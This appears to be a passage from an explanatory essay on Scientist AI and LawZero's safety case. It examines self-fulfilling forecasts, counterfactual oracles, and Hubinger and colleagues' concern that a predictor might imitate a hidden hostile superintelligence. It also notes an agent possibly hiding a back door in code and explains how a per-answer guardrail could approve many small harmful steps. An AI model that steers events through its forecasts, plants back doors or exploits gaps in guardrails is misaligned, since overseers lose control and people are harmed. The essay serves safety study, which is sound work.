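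### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an honest predictor can influence events, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50% or lower, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Two different forecasts are then accurate:

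| Published forecast | Depositors' reaction | Actual chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay calm | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | Withdraw their money | 99% | 0.06 |

The penalty is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, as in the training of language models. The 99% forecast has the lower penalty because near-certain events are easier to predict. Suppose a developer tries two versions of the system on 1,000 such banks each. One version always forecasts 10%, and about 100 of its banks fail. The other always forecasts 99%, and about 990 fail. A developer who keeps the version with the lower penalty will keep the one whose forecasts cause more banks to fail. This can happen without the developer intending it and without either version having a goal.

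Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company that makes this kind of system. An intern warns that a machine whose forecasts everyone uses can't be a passive observer, because stocks will rise if it predicts they will. Even if the machine has no goal of influencing anyone, training that rewards accuracy also rewards forecasts that came true only because people believed them.

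Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that self-fulfilling predictions from a very powerful predictor could lead to bad futures. The most predictable futures are not usually good ones, and dead people are easier to predict than living people. Readers might refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible, but they could still bring about one that only looked good. Sometimes they could not refuse even a future that looked terrible. For example, a depositor who sees a 99% forecast of a bank run is better off withdrawing, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

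This pressure doesn't exist if a model learns only from old records that its forecasts could not have affected. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such training doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence either, so it is unclear what the model would do once people started reading its forecasts.

LawZero's safety case forbids developers to train a predictor on the effects of its own published forecasts, or to choose between versions on that basis. This rule would prevent the mistake with the banks. Customers could still make a similar choice by comparing forecasting companies' past accuracy and buying from the most accurate one.

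Bengio and colleagues also use an example to show what a stricter, mathematical version of the rule would prevent. They imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor publishes a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could steer the number towards +5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it was below 5 and a likely fall whenever it was above. The stricter rule requires mirror-image forecasts, so a predictor that gives a 70% chance of a rise at +3 must give a 70% chance of a fall at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer it towards zero.

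### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

Another remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described in 2017. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the developer scores only the hidden answers. The oracle therefore learns to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and influencing readers does not raise its score.

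This remedy makes the answers less accurate when people read them. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle forecasts 20%, which reassures depositors and lowers the real chance to 10%. For a weaker bank, the oracle might forecast 60%, and publishing that would cause a rush of withdrawals and raise the real chance to 99%. The remedy removes the oracle's incentive to cause a bank run, but someone still has to decide whether to publish the forecast. Training is also slower. If the device hides one answer in 100, the developer can learn from only 1% of the outcomes.

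Hubinger and colleagues were generally pessimistic about this approach for powerful models. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told to assume its answer was ignored might infer that something strange was happening, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Other predictors might also forecast the hidden answer, and people might act on those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about telling the model to assume a world without powerful AI.

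Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the estimator what would happen if it gave different answers. In the bank example, it would report that either forecast, 10% or 99%, would come true if it were given, and a separate program would choose between them. The researchers say that how to get accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

Choosing between the forecasts is also difficult. One rule they suggest is to pick the forecast that commits least about the future, which would be 10% here. But if the bank had a 1% chance of failing when depositors stayed calm and a 90% chance when they rushed to withdraw, the rule would select 90% because it is closer to even odds, and that forecast would cause a bank run. The safety case also allows the program to consider safety, using explicit rules that people can inspect, but whoever wrote those rules would then be deciding which banks survived.

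### Asking for something improbable

Hubinger and colleagues also studied how to get useful research out of a model that predicts text. The user might describe a situation in which researchers have already solved a problem, and ask the model to predict what they wrote. The danger is that the model might instead predict what a hostile AI would write.

Suppose a model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake any document a user might ask for. It also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will work out how to make AI safe within a year. If the user asks for the paper announcing that solution, these estimates make the hostile AI about 100 times as likely as people to have written it. The model will then probably write what it predicts such an AI would write, even though the model itself isn't hostile. The risk is lower if the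 AI would be less likely to fake that particular paper.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for less ambitious work that people could plausibly have produced, or for work from a world where AI progress had stopped. They don't expect this to remain safe once users want results beyond anything a human society could achieve.

Scientist AI should be less exposed to this problem because it would estimate whether a claim is true rather than predict what someone would write. The problem could return if users asked what an expert would do. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose blocking all questions about how agents behave. Since people are agents, this would rule out many questions about elections, markets and wars.

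### Faster AI research and misuse

Scientist AI could speed up all kinds of research, including work on more powerful AI. In the 2025 plan, it would suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right. For the lake, it might recommend measuring oxygen in a similar lake with no farms nearby. People would do the experiment and add the result to the data. The same process could help a company find better training methods, which it could use to build agents.

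Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to investigate whether and how people could build a superintelligent agent safely. One reason to build such an agent would be to defend people against a rogue one. They argue that an honest predictor would be a safer source of help than an agent, which might hide a back door in the code it wrote. They also want strong assurances before each new step, but a rival company might use the same system without waiting for those assurances.

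A guardrail would have difficulty preventing this. In LawZero's design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. If one small improvement in training raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.01%, the difference is probably too small to trigger the guardrail. But a hundred answers with the same proportional effect would raise the chance to about 2.7%, and a guardrail that judged each answer separately could approve all of them.

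Honest answers could also be more useful to someone designing a weapon. Wrong answers held back the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, and Scientist AI should make fewer such mistakes. A user could also turn it into an agent by running it in a loop like Auto-GPT's. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system block dangerous questions and answers, but say laws and international treaties are also needed. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the full system. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents people build on top of the predictor.

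### Would agents outcompete it?

Scientist AI faces the economic pressure towards agents that Gwern described. It also requires a new training method, while its competitors can keep improving one that already works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the proposal an architectural "safety bet" and notes that most attempts at safety by design differ significantly from the usual way of training leading models.

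The safety case argues that contextualised data keep all the information in ordinary text, so a predictor trained on them could in principle match a language model of the same size, using the same computing power. The authors have not tested this. Matching capability matters even if people use Scientist AI only to check agents, because the 2025 plan requires the checker to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the largest AI companies.

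Gwern raised a related objection about tool AIs in general, arguing that strong prediction may require agency because a system learns faster if it chooses what to study. Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing an informative experiment is itself a probability calculation, and that people can run the experiment. Their reply works for experiments that take months but is less convincing for programming, where an agent can test and revise its work in seconds.

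In his newest reply, Bengio accepts that people want agents. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and now believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Bengio also thinks the new design need not cost more than current ones. If he is right, companies would have much less reason to reject it. But they would then be using an agent, and its safety would depend partly on the code that turns probabilities into actions, which the July theorem doesn't cover.
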